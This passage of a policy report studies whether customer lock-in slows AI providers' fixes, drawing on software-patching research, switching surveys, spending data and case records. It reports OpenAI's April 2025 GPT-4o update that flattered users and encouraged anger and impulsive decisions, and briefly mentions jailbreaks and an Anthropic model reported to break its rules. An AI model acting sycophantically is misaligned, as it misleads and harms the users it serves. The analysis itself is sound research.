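Some flaws still have no patch when a study ends, and leaving them out would make companies look faster than they are. A *hazard model* deals with this by estimating the chance that a patch appears on a given day if none has appeared so far. An unpatched flaw then counts as evidence for every day it has gone without a patch. A common version is

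*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*(*t*) is the chance of a patch on day *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is the chance in a baseline case. Each *x* is a circumstance, such as the severity of the flaw or whether it is public, and each *b* measures how strongly that circumstance affects the chance of a patch. If *b* for publicity is 0.9, a public flaw is exp(0.9), or about 2.5, times as likely to be patched on any given day as an otherwise similar flaw that isn't public.

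The table shows what that multiplier would do to a made-up company with a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day.

| | Flaw is private | Flaw is public |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of a patch | 1% | 2.5% |
| Patched within 30 days | 26% | 53% |
| Patched within 90 days | 60% | 90% |
| Average wait | 100 days | 40 days |

In practice the daily chance varies. It may jump just before a deadline, for example, or on the day of a regular monthly update.

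### Browser makers

Jo tested the browser model described earlier on 586 cases from January 2007 to December 2016, each pairing a flaw with a browser it affected. The cases came from the Zero Day Initiative, a similar programme called iDefense, and Google's Project Zero. Every flaw in the data had a patch, so Jo used ordinary regressions instead of a hazard model, and the data can't show whether competition affects the chance that a company never fixes a flaw.

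Patch time averaged 100 days and ranged from 0 to 302. Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the cases and Chrome for only 32, although the US National Vulnerability Database lists slightly more flaws for Chrome over the same period. The results mostly describe how Microsoft's patching changed as the browser market changed.

Jo measured market concentration in two ways. One was the number of browser makers with more than 0.5 per cent of the market, which varied between four and eight. The other was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the companies' squared market shares. The index is 0.25 for four equal companies and 0.5 for two.

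Patches came about five days sooner with one fewer competitor. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with patches coming roughly 9 to 11 days sooner, depending on the type of regression. These estimates control for the flaw's severity and type, the browser's age and maker, whether the flaw became public early, and a steady trend over time. They are consistent with Jo's model, which predicts that once there are two companies, each additional competitor reduces effort.

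Five days is small compared with some of the other effects. Patches for Firefox came about 24 days sooner than patches for Internet Explorer. Patch times also fell by about a day and a half each quarter, or nearly 60 days over the decade. That trend makes the effect of concentration harder to estimate, because every browser had the same number of competitors at any given time and Jo could only compare one period with another. Controlling for a steady trend does not remove the influence of sudden changes, such as a company reorganising its security team.

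### What happens when one browser dominates

Jo counted a browser as dominant if it had at least 40 per cent of the market when its maker learned of the flaw, and repeated the analysis with a threshold of 50 per cent. Only about 75 cases met the first threshold and about 50 met the second. Jo concluded that dominant companies patch more slowly, and that having fewer competitors speeds up their patches less than it speeds up other companies' patches.

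The first conclusion depends on the number of competitors, because Jo's regressions let the effect of dominance vary with it. The next table shows the difference between a dominant company and any other, calculated from Jo's estimates. The difference is in days for the linear regression and a percentage for the count regression, which is designed for whole-number outcomes.

| Browser makers in the market | Linear, 40% threshold | Linear, 50% threshold | Count, 40% threshold | Count, 50% threshold |
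|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 days slower | 6 days slower | 109% longer | 141% longer |
| 7 | 20 days faster | 15 days faster | 4% shorter | 54% shorter |
| 8 | 29 days faster | 22 days faster | 26% shorter | 74% shorter |

The data had an average of 6.8 browser makers. With that many makers, a dominant company is estimated to patch about as fast as other companies or faster. Dominance is associated with slower patching only when there are few competitors, which is a narrower finding than Jo's conclusion.

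Even the narrower finding is shaky. In Jo's linear regressions, neither term involving dominance is statistically distinguishable from zero. Both terms are significant in the count regressions that include dominance, but those regressions also estimate that patches became slower over the years and took longer for more severe flaws. The linear regressions and the count regressions without dominance estimate the opposite on both points, so there may be a problem with how the count regressions that include dominance fit the data.

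*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) repeated the analysis with data from 2009 to 2018. It reached a similar but milder conclusion, that concentration can speed up patching but this benefit weakens when a company becomes excessively dominant. Eight of the ten years overlap with the earlier data, so the second study is only a partial check on the first. However, it adds cases from a period when Chrome had more than half the market, which makes the results less likely to reflect Microsoft's habits alone.

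### Companies that share a flaw

Different products sometimes contain the same flaw, for example because their makers used the same code. The number of companies affected varies from one flaw to another, and Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used this variation to test whether a company patches sooner when others have the same problem. Their data cover many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003, according to Jo.

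They distinguished between a direct effect, which comes from affected companies that compete in the same market, and an indirect effect, which comes from affected companies that sell something else. Suppose a database and a music player share a flaw. If the music company patches first, attackers can study its patch and learn how to attack the database. The database company therefore has a reason to hurry even though none of its customers would switch to a music player. If a rival database has the flaw too, customers can also compare how quickly the two companies respond.

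Both effects led to faster patches. In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), an early version of the study, Arora, Forman and colleagues estimated that the risk of another company's patch exposing the flaw brought patches forward by about 24 days. Competition for customers brought them forward by 52 days on average.

The 52-day figure is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the threat of customers leaving, since the suggested cause is that customers penalise the slower company. But the researchers inferred this from patch dates and did not observe customers leaving. Companies might also hurry because a rival's patch embarrasses them or gives their engineers something to copy.

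This seems to contradict Jo's finding that patches come sooner with fewer competitors, but the two studies counted competitors differently. Jo counted every significant browser maker, whether or not it had the flaw. Arora, Forman and colleagues counted the companies with the same flaw, among which a rival's quick patch makes a delay easy to notice. Customers may have several alternatives without knowing which handles flaws best. For AI providers, this suggests that the number of rivals matters less than whether deployers can compare how those rivals respond to the same failure.

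The early version also found that a company with 10 per cent higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. If each further 10 per cent increase had the same effect, doubling sales would bring patches forward by about 18 days. This supports the earlier argument that a larger customer base raises the return on a fix, though companies with higher sales may patch sooner because they have more engineers.

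### Making flaws public

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) contains the best-known estimate of how disclosure affects patching. They combined records from CERT, an organisation that coordinates reports of security flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus, covering 420 flaws and 1,429 pairs of a flaw and a company whose product had it. Using a hazard model, they found that a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on a given day once the flaw was public. They estimated that publishing every flaw immediately would bring patches forward by 35 days on average.

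Immediate publication also tells attackers about a flaw before anyone can install a patch, so a faster patch does not necessarily mean less harm.

Disclosure had a similarly large effect in Jo's study. Patches came nearly 50 days sooner when the flaw became public within the reporting programme's normal period of secrecy. Some of this may be because fast patches cause early disclosure. Project Zero, for example, publishes a flaw when a patch comes out, or after 90 days if none has. If a company patches a flaw in 60 days, the flaw becomes public early, and Jo's data would record this as an early disclosure followed by a fast patch.

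The effect of disclosure on patching speed is also hard to separate from the effect of the kind of flaw. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data shared by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues. Before any adjustment, public flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones. The blog suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that companies deal with those first.

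After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blog Shape of Code concluded that patches took 35 per cent longer when the flaw was private. This appears to misread the figure, which comes from a hazard model. In such a model, a higher number means a greater daily chance of a patch, so the figure implies that private flaws got patches sooner. In the same estimates, private reporting of a flaw of average severity was associated with faster patching in 2001 and 2002 but slower patching in 2003. The model explained little of the variation in patch times, and the blogger described the averaging as "hand waving". The analysis is too rough to overturn the original result, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on the way researchers handle severity and timing.

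*Longitudinal Vulnerability Lifecycle Analysis* (Albedah, Gashi and Howe, 2026) covers more than 278,000 flaws recorded between 1999 and 2025. Among those with a patch, 87 per cent had one by the day the flaw became public. Companies now often repair a flaw before it is publicised, and the pressure on them comes from knowing that publication is approaching.

Recent timelines are consistent with this. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 Zero Day Initiative cases and found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Jo says the programme normally keeps a flaw secret for four months, so many companies may be working to that deadline. If so, the programme's rules could affect patch time more than the number of competitors does, at least for flaws that outsiders report.

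### Pressure from legislation

Laws can also speed up repairs by a company whose customers have no alternative supplier. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, applied a hazard model to records from software makers' websites, the National Vulnerability Database and the US government's emergency response team. They found that companies patched flaws faster under legislative pressure.

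Companies also acted faster on flaws that could expose confidential data or let someone alter it than on flaws that could make a system unavailable. Customers usually notice an outage, while a data leak can go undetected for months. If the threat of losing customers were the main reason for patching, one might expect companies to fix flaws that cause outages at least as quickly. Data protection laws could explain the difference, but so could the greater damage a leak can do.

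If AI providers also respond to what the law covers, they may be quicker to repair a model that reveals personal data than one that gives dangerous advice, whatever their customers' switching costs.

### Newer evidence from cloud and AI companies

Recent research covers companies closer to today's AI market but still concerns ordinary security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws. The group included Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared them with Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not use the model. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

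Several of these companies sell cloud services or business software that customers would find hard to replace, yet they kept up with a surge in discoveries. Having many dependent customers therefore does not by itself prevent prompt repair. But Mosk did not measure switching costs, and the companies might have patched even faster if customers could leave more easily. The companies were also unusually large, and Anthropic had chosen them for the programme.

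The companies found more of the flaws themselves, while outside researchers reported about half as many in their products as before. This could make patch time harder to study, because an outsider who reports a flaw knows when the company learned of it, whereas the public may never learn how long a company took to repair a flaw it found itself. The same problem arises when an AI provider discovers a model's harmful behaviour through its own tests.

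Two other studies also measured patch times. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) followed flaws in the source code of applications, and *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covered code packages that projects built on language models depend on. Their patch times look much shorter than those from the browser market, partly because they measure from different starting points or cover different flaws.

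| Data | What the researchers timed | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers, 2007–2016 (Jo) | From the report to the patch | 100 days (average) |
| Zero Day Initiative, 2016–2026 (Lbath and colleagues) | From the report to the fix | 96–119 days (yearly medians) |
| Application source code (*The Secret Life of CVEs*) | From the report to a patch in the code | 34 days (median) |
| Packages used in language-model projects | From public disclosure to the first fixed release, if there was no earlier fix | 25 days (median) |

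In the last group, makers had already fixed 69 per cent of the flaws before disclosure, so the 25-day figure covers only the 28 per cent fixed later. The median for critical flaws was 15 days. An AI provider that took 30 days to repair a model would look fast compared with the first two rows and ordinary compared with the third. Comparing providers would require measuring repair times from the same starting point and for similar failures.

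Many AI companies do not yet have a process for receiving the reports that would start a disclosure deadline. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI models or products. Only 64 per cent had a channel for reporting security flaws, and 18 per cent explicitly mentioned flaws specific to AI. The policies concentrated on technical weaknesses, while most publicly recorded AI incidents involved unsafe content. A parent whose child received dangerous advice from a talking toy might therefore have no obvious way to report it.

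### From security flaws to model behaviour

None of the patching studies measured switching costs, and market share is a poor substitute. Jo's measure would classify a browser with half the market as dominant even if its users could install another in five minutes, but not a supplier with 3 per cent of the market for hospital record systems, even if its customers would need two years to leave. Browser users face some switching costs, such as losing connected services, but Jo had no data on how these varied between users or over time.

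Browsers are also free, so Jo's results, like the model behind them, are a poor guide to large deployers that negotiate their own fees.

A security flaw usually has a clearer repair than a model's behaviour, because engineers can often reproduce the attack, change the code and check that the attack no longer works. Even so, Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. With an AI model, there may be no clear point at which the repair is complete. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4 per cent of relevant conversations, and updates reduce this to 1 per cent after 10 days and 0.1 per cent after 60 days. A researcher could record the patch time as either 10 or 60 days, depending on how much remaining harm they accept. A provider that stopped at the first update might appear faster than one that kept working on the problem.

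Another difference is the role of attackers. Publishing a security flaw makes a patch urgent partly because criminals can start using the flaw, and Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks grew by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Publicizing an AI *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, creates a similar danger. A newspaper report that a chatbot misjudged a medical question does not make the chatbot more dangerous in the same way. The estimate that disclosure makes a patch nearly two and a half times as likely on a given day is therefore a better guide to jailbreaks than to ordinary mistakes, although it comes from software more than 20 years old.

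These studies do suggest how to test lock-in more directly. Some jailbreaks work on several providers' models, so researchers could compare how quickly each provider blocks the same one, much as Arora, Forman and colleagues did with shared flaws. A hazard model for this could be

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*D* + *b*₂*L* + *b*₃*DL*)

Here *D* is 1 if the jailbreak is public and 0 otherwise, and *L* directly measures the switching costs of the provider's customers. If lock-in slows the repair of private failures, *b*₂ will be negative. The sign of *b*₃ would help explain why disclosure works. If disclosure works mainly by prompting customers to leave, it should have less effect on providers whose customers are locked in, and *b*₃ will be negative. If disclosure works mainly by giving regulators evidence that locked-in deployers would not have collected, *b*₃ will be positive. Researchers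 would need data from enough providers to separate the effect of lock-in from each company's habits, but only a few companies develop the leading closed models.

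## Surveys and spending records: how hard leaving is and how often it happens

Providers don't appear to publish any measure of how hard their customers would find it to leave. Surveys give companies' own accounts of switching, while payment and usage records show where customers' money and requests went.

### What a deployer has to replace

Many companies send their requests through a *gateway*, software that sits between their applications and the models. Engineers can then change models by editing one line of code, as Marshall (2026) explains in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, also gives its customers a common request format and one place to pay. These services remove only part of the switching cost.

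| Part | What moving involves | Does a gateway or common interface remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | Rewriting the code that calls the model | Yes, mostly |
| Prompts | Rewording instructions that engineers wrote for one model | No |
| Tests | Running them again and deciding whether changed answers are acceptable | No, though it makes side-by-side tests easier |
| Fine-tuned models | Training the replacement on the same examples | No |
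| Stored embeddings | Processing the whole archive again with a new model | No |
| Agent tools | Reconnecting tools and resetting what agents may do | Partly, if the tools use an open protocol |
| Contracts | Agreeing new terms, and perhaps paying for unused commitments | Partly, if the gateway sells access to both models |
| Security approval | Checking how another company will handle the deployer's data | Usually not, because the data goes to a new company |
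| Staff knowledge | Learning where the new model fails | No |

*Embeddings* are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of documents so that software can search them. Embeddings from different models are incompatible, so a law firm that changed its embedding model would have to convert its whole archive again. It could postpone this by changing only the model that writes the answers.

Fine-tuning adds to switching costs because it has to be repeated for each new model. Ren Zhang, who leads AI product work at PayPal, told VentureBeat that the company had decided to do less fine-tuning, partly for this reason. Wang and colleagues found the same trend among large companies, which now rely more on prompts and on sending different tasks to different models. This part of switching costs may therefore be shrinking, at least for large deployers.

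Agent tools may be getting harder to replace. An AI agent works inside a *harness*, the code that feeds the model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, said that engineers tailor this code to the model they start with, and a new model may then behave differently inside it. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) compares the problem to leaving Oracle's databases. Companies could move their standard database queries to another supplier, but over the years they had written much of their business logic in a language that ran only on Oracle's software. Messer is an entrepreneur arguing a case, but the comparison explains why a common request format may not make switching much easier for a deployer whose agents depend on one provider's platform.

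Staff knowledge is the hardest part to price. The consultancy BCG warns of "cognitive lock-in", in which employees come to rely on a model's reasoning and can no longer explain decisions without it. Xu and colleagues describe a milder, learning-based lock-in, in which a deployer gets better at adapting one provider's model. BCG adds that models with downloadable weights can also create dependencies, for example on the team that runs them.

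A gateway also costs money. OpenRouter charges 5.5 per cent when customers buy credit, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The deployer in the earlier example, paying $1 million a year, would spend an extra $165,000 in fees over three years to make a $600,000 move somewhat cheaper.

### What companies report about switching

Marshall describes VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, which covered completed changes of model. Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* covers both expectations and past attempts to switch. IBM and Oxford Economics asked how difficult switching would be, in a study summarised in IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. In an older survey, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked whether teams had changed provider. BigDATAwire published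 the results, and TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that the survey drew on 150 technical decision-makers.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Main answer | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, October 2026 | People working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees | Whether the company had replaced the model in a live system in the past year while keeping the application around it | 47% had, and 70% of those needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering | Publishes news and runs events for AI buyers |
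| Zapier, 2026 | 500 US executives | How quickly they could change AI vendor, and whether they had tried | 89% said within four weeks; 66% had tried, and 42% of those found it smooth | Sells software that connects companies to many AI models |
| IBM, February–April 2026 | 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries | Whether switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult | 71% said yes | Sells AI software and consulting |
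| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 150 technical decision-makers | Whether they had changed provider in the past year | 11% had; 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider | Invests in Anthropic |

The VentureBeat survey is the best guide to how much work switching takes, because it covered changes that companies had actually made to systems in use. Of those that had replaced a model, only 13 per cent said it took almost no effort, and 36 per cent said it took more than a month. The new model did at least as well as the old one in 55 per cent of cases. In the other 45 per cent, either performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the original model.

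Replacing a model often means upgrading to the same provider's next one. In Menlo's survey, only about one in seven teams that changed models also changed provider. If the same held for VentureBeat's respondents, about 7 per cent of their companies would have moved a live system to a different provider within the year. This estimate is rough because it combines surveys taken more than a year apart, but 47 per cent is clearly too high for the share that changed provider.

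The gap Zapier reports between confidence and reality is probably smaller than it looks. Executives estimated how long a move would take, while those who had tried one reported how well it went. A move can be troublesome and still take less than a month. In VentureBeat's survey, nearly two-thirds of companies that had replaced a model did not report more than a month of work. Zapier also asked about AI platforms in general, which could include a writing assistant that an office can replace in an afternoon.

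The IBM figure measures opinion, which may not be well informed. In the same study, 91 per cent of respondents said they did not fully understand their organisation's dependence on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. A more revealing result is that 72 per cent would accept a 20 per cent increase in costs in return for more flexibility. For a company spending $7 million a year on language models, the average that Wang and colleagues found among large companies, that would be an extra $1.4 million a year. People say in surveys that they would spend more than they actually budget, but the answer suggests that many executives think it is worth paying to reduce the risk of dependence.

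IBM and Zapier both gain if companies worry about lock-in, and the results depend heavily on how a survey asks about it. Zapier found that 81 per cent of respondents were at least a little concerned about depending on particular vendors. VentureBeat's August 2026 survey asked 169 people for their main concern about letting a model provider control their agents. Only 16 per cent chose lock-in, although 28 per cent chose inflexibility across models and tools, which is much the same problem. Marshall (2026) reports these figures in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* and notes that the respondents selected themselves.

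### Market shares and new spending

Providers' market shares have changed far more than one might expect if customers rarely left. The next table gives Menlo Ventures' estimates of how companies divided their spending on model access, and of all enterprise spending on using generative AI. The latest figures come from its *2026* (2026), and *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) collects most of the earlier ones.

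| Year | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's share | Total enterprise spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | $1.7 billion |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | $8.5 billion |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | $33 billion |
| 2026 | 31% | 55% | $177 billion |

A provider can lose market share without losing a customer when the market is growing. Menlo estimated that spending on model access rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, while OpenAI's share fell from about 34 to 25 per cent. If those shares apply to spending, OpenAI's revenue from enterprises rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion. Google's share fell from 21 per cent in 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026. If spending on model access grew as fast as the total in the table, Google's revenue from it more than doubled in the same year.

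*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* concludes that companies add providers and seldom replace one with another. The share figures are consistent with that but cannot prove it, because growth elsewhere can hide departures. For example, if a provider earning $100 million loses $25 million to a rival and gains $60 million from new customers, its total revenue shows only a 35 per cent rise.

Menlo also reports that 55 per cent of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets rather than existing software or labour budgets. The figure does not distinguish new AI customers from those who switched between AI providers.

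The shares are uncertain. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56 per cent, roughly twice Menlo's figure for 2025. Their survey excluded start-ups, among which Anthropic's coding models were popular, so both estimates could be right for the companies they cover. Still, each firm invests in the company it found ahead, Wang and colleagues' firm in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic.

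### Companies that use several providers

Deployers that already use a second provider have its contract and security approval in place. Wang and colleagues found that 81 per cent of large companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier.

Payment records show a similar pattern among smaller companies. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports what US businesses paid for in October 2026 through Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Of these businesses, 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that bought AI.

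*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp counts a business as a provider's customer if it makes any payment to that provider during the month. A business that keeps one cheap subscription and moves everything else to a rival therefore still counts as a customer of both. Ramp's figures also miss large companies that pay through other systems, and many of those companies buy models through a cloud company.

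A company that uses several providers may still be unable to move a particular product from one to another. In the IBM study, 73 per cent of executives said their company intentionally used several vendors, but 69 per cent said this was partly because separate business units made their own decisions. For example, a bank's fraud team might depend on one provider and its call centre on another, and each may find it hard to switch.

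Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to study how companies divided their use among AI models. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those companies still relied on a single model for over 90 per cent of their use, which the researchers took as a sign of experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the records are better evidence of companies using several models than of companies using several providers.

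Some companies also use an agent platform without relying on it. In VentureBeat's August survey, 75 companies used OpenAI's agent platform, and 52 of them made it their main one. Anthropic's platform was used by 45 companies and was the main one for 17 of them. Most companies using Anthropic's platform could probably have dropped it without rebuilding their main system.

### What happens when a rival releases a better model

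OpenRouter comes close to a market without technical barriers, since a developer can switch to any of its models by changing the model name. If customers there still don't switch, the work of rewriting the connection can't be what keeps them.

Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the top ten models in December had existed in February. Yet Demirer and colleagues found little sign that users switched providers when a new model came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week without any visible drop in the use of rival models. It was free in at least one popular coding tool, which probably brought in new use.

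Providers therefore gained and lost the lead mainly because new use went to different providers. But the comparisons covered only 20 days on either side of each release, so they would not show the move of a live system that takes more than a month, as over a third did in VentureBeat's survey. Gradual departures could also be mistaken for slower growth. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model levelled off as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ground, with no sudden change on the release date.

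Customers responded less than one might expect to price differences, even for an identical model. Several companies often host the same open model on OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 1 per cent increase in one host's price reduced its use by about 1.1 per cent in the short run. A host that raised its price by 10 per cent would therefore lose about a tenth of its use, although customers could get the same model elsewhere without changing a prompt. Some may not have noticed the difference, or may have preferred a host they trusted. Inattention could also protect a provider that has not fixed a failure.

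MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users even on OpenRouter, and it offers three possible explanations. Two are switching costs: testing a new model may be expensive, and users may have built applications around the old one. The third is that the models may suit different jobs.

Other figures from OpenRouter measure how long users stay with a model, so they can overstate how often customers leave a provider. The investor Tunguz (2025) reports that most models lose 60 to 70 per cent of their users within a month. Tunguz (2026) puts retention after five months at about 40 per cent for the most successful models, compared with roughly 90 per cent for ordinary software companies. In these figures, a developer who moved from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 would count as a lost user even though Anthropic kept the customer. The figures also include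 people who tried a model once and never built anything on it.

### Are AI coding tools making it cheaper to leave?

Sobrado (2026) argues in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* that painful migrations once allowed vendors to get lazy, but that AI can now do the tedious work, so customers can bargain harder. If so, the tools that deepen dependence on AI providers could also help restore customers' threat to leave.

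The effect should vary between the parts of switching cost. A coding agent can rewrite the software that calls a model, adapt hundreds of prompts overnight and draft new tests. It can't decide whether a hospital should accept a slightly different answer about a drug, or sign a contract. Suppose the $600,000 switching cost in the earlier example breaks down as follows, and AI tools halve the cost of rewriting and leave the rest unchanged:

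| Part | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and software | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| Testing and judging the results | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Contracts and security approval | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Retraining staff | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $440,000 |

The deployer would gain $450,000 over three years by leaving, slightly more than switching now costs, so it leaves. If the tools had cut the rewriting by only 40 per cent, switching would have cost $472,000 and the deployer would have stayed. Modest savings can therefore change the decision only for deployers already close to leaving.

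The evidence for a large fall in switching costs is thin. Companies already had capable coding agents when VentureBeat ran its October survey, and Menlo estimates that sales of the model providers' own coding agents had grown from $1 billion to $24 billion within a year. Yet 70 per cent of the companies that replaced a model still needed weeks or more, though those moves might have taken months without the tools. VentureBeat found no significant change between September and October in the share of companies whose replacement went badly, but one month is too short to reveal a trend. Researchers would need to ask the same question over several years and find out how much of the work the tools did.

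Easier migration also helps customers adopt the same provider's corrected model, so AI tools could help safety fixes reach products sooner even if hardly anyone changed provider.

### Safety as a reason for leaving

Menlo has twice published companies' reasons for changing models, and both lists include a category related to safety. Willison (2024) quotes the 2024 results, and heise's *Changing of the guard* gives the mid-2025 results. Respondents could evidently name more than one reason.

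| Reason | 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety (2024) or security and compliance (2025) | 46% | 22% |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Performance | 42% | 61% |

In 2024 the safety category came slightly ahead of price and performance, but by mid-2025 it was well behind both. The wording had changed from "safety" to "compliance", and the 2024 question covered moves to any new model, including one from the same provider, so the drop doesn't prove that companies had stopped caring about safety. The safety and compliance categories also both mix harmful model behaviour with other problems. A bank that left because a provider stored its data in the wrong country would count, and a hospital that left because a chatbot gave dangerous advice might too.

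The 2025 figure may rest on very few people. If only the 11 per cent of respondents who had changed provider gave their reasons, that would be about 16 people, and the 22 per cent who named security and compliance would be three or four of them. Taken at face value, the two percentages imply that a provider with 100 customers would lose two or three a year for security and compliance reasons of all kinds, and few of those would be leaving over any one failure.

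The newer surveys contain little more about safety. VentureBeat did not ask companies why they had replaced a model. In Zapier's survey, 44 per cent of respondents worried about declining service quality and 41 per cent about sudden price rises, but the published list of concerns does not include harmful answers. Price appears to be attracting more attention. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that the share of companies naming the cost of model use as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11 per cent in August 2026 to 23 per cent in September.

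Concern about safety may also lead companies to protect themselves instead of leaving. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that the typical company runs three platforms for coordinating agents, partly to avoid lock-in and partly because it distrusts vendors' security and permission controls and wants to impose its own. A deployer that can contain a failure with its own controls has less reason to leave, so the provider loses less by not repairing it.

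### How much spending is contested

None of these sources measures the contested share of spending, but they show that it depends on how much spending is new and where the new spending comes from. By Menlo's figures, about four-fifths of enterprise AI spending in September 2026 had been added within the past year. Some of it went to first projects, for which a company could choose any provider. The rest came from existing products sending more requests to the model they already used, which a locked-in deployer can do without making a new choice.

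The next table varies how much new and older spending a rival could win, and compares Menlo's growth rate with a much slower one. Kharazian found that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65 per cent in October 2026, which would come to about 22 per cent over a year if that pace continued.

| New spending open to rivals | Older spending open to rivals | Contested share if spending grows 5.4 times in a year | Contested share if it grows 22% in a year |
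|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| 50% | 10% | 43% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 46% | 34% |
| 75% | 30% | 67% | 38% |

The percentages in the first two columns are assumptions. The 10 per cent figure for the open share of older spending is close to the share of teams that changed provider in Menlo's 2025 survey. It is probably too low, because many satisfied customers could leave but don't want to. With very fast growth, the number of older customers who are locked in hardly matters, because raising the open share of older spending from 10 to 30 per cent adds only about four percentage points to the total contested share. With slower growth, the same change doubles the contested share. So if lock-in does weaken repair, the effect could have been small during the boom and could become much larger as growth slows.

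Revenue is also concentrated in a few customers, which an average doesn't show. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data. In a sample of some 85,000 businesses, that is about 850 companies, mostly technology, finance and technical firms backed by venture capital. They probably have the engineers to change provider, but some will also have built the most elaborate agent systems on one provider's tools, which would make leaving harder. The contested share of revenue depends largely on which situation is more common among these companies, and a survey that weights every company equally can't show that.

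Providers are better placed to find out, because they can see which customers send fewer requests after a rival cuts its prices and whether those customers also send fewer after news of a safety failure.

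## Case records: what led providers to fix failures after release

Providers rarely publish what they know about why customers leave, but they sometimes explain how they handled a failure. Customers, journalists and regulators have documented other failures. The cases from 2025 and 2026 include an update that OpenAI withdrew within days, a flaw that Microsoft took about five months to repair, and an Anthropic model that stayed on sale after a researcher reported that it broke the company's own rules.

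### Updates that providers reversed within days

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday user feedback and other signals had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

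OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Most of them could have opened a rival chatbot within minutes, which gave OpenAI good reason to act quickly. But the wish to please users had also helped cause the failure. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the people who tried it before release seemed to like it. When customers enjoy a harmful behaviour, fixing it is more likely to drive them away than leaving it in place.

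The blogger Willison (2025) also wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already been in touch about the story. OpenAI had finished the rollback by then, so it is unclear how much the press affected the decision to roll back. OpenAI credits user feedback and its own monitoring, but a company might be expected to give that explanation.

A deployer using an older pinned version of GPT-4o would not have received the update, so pinning can keep out new failures as well as fixes.

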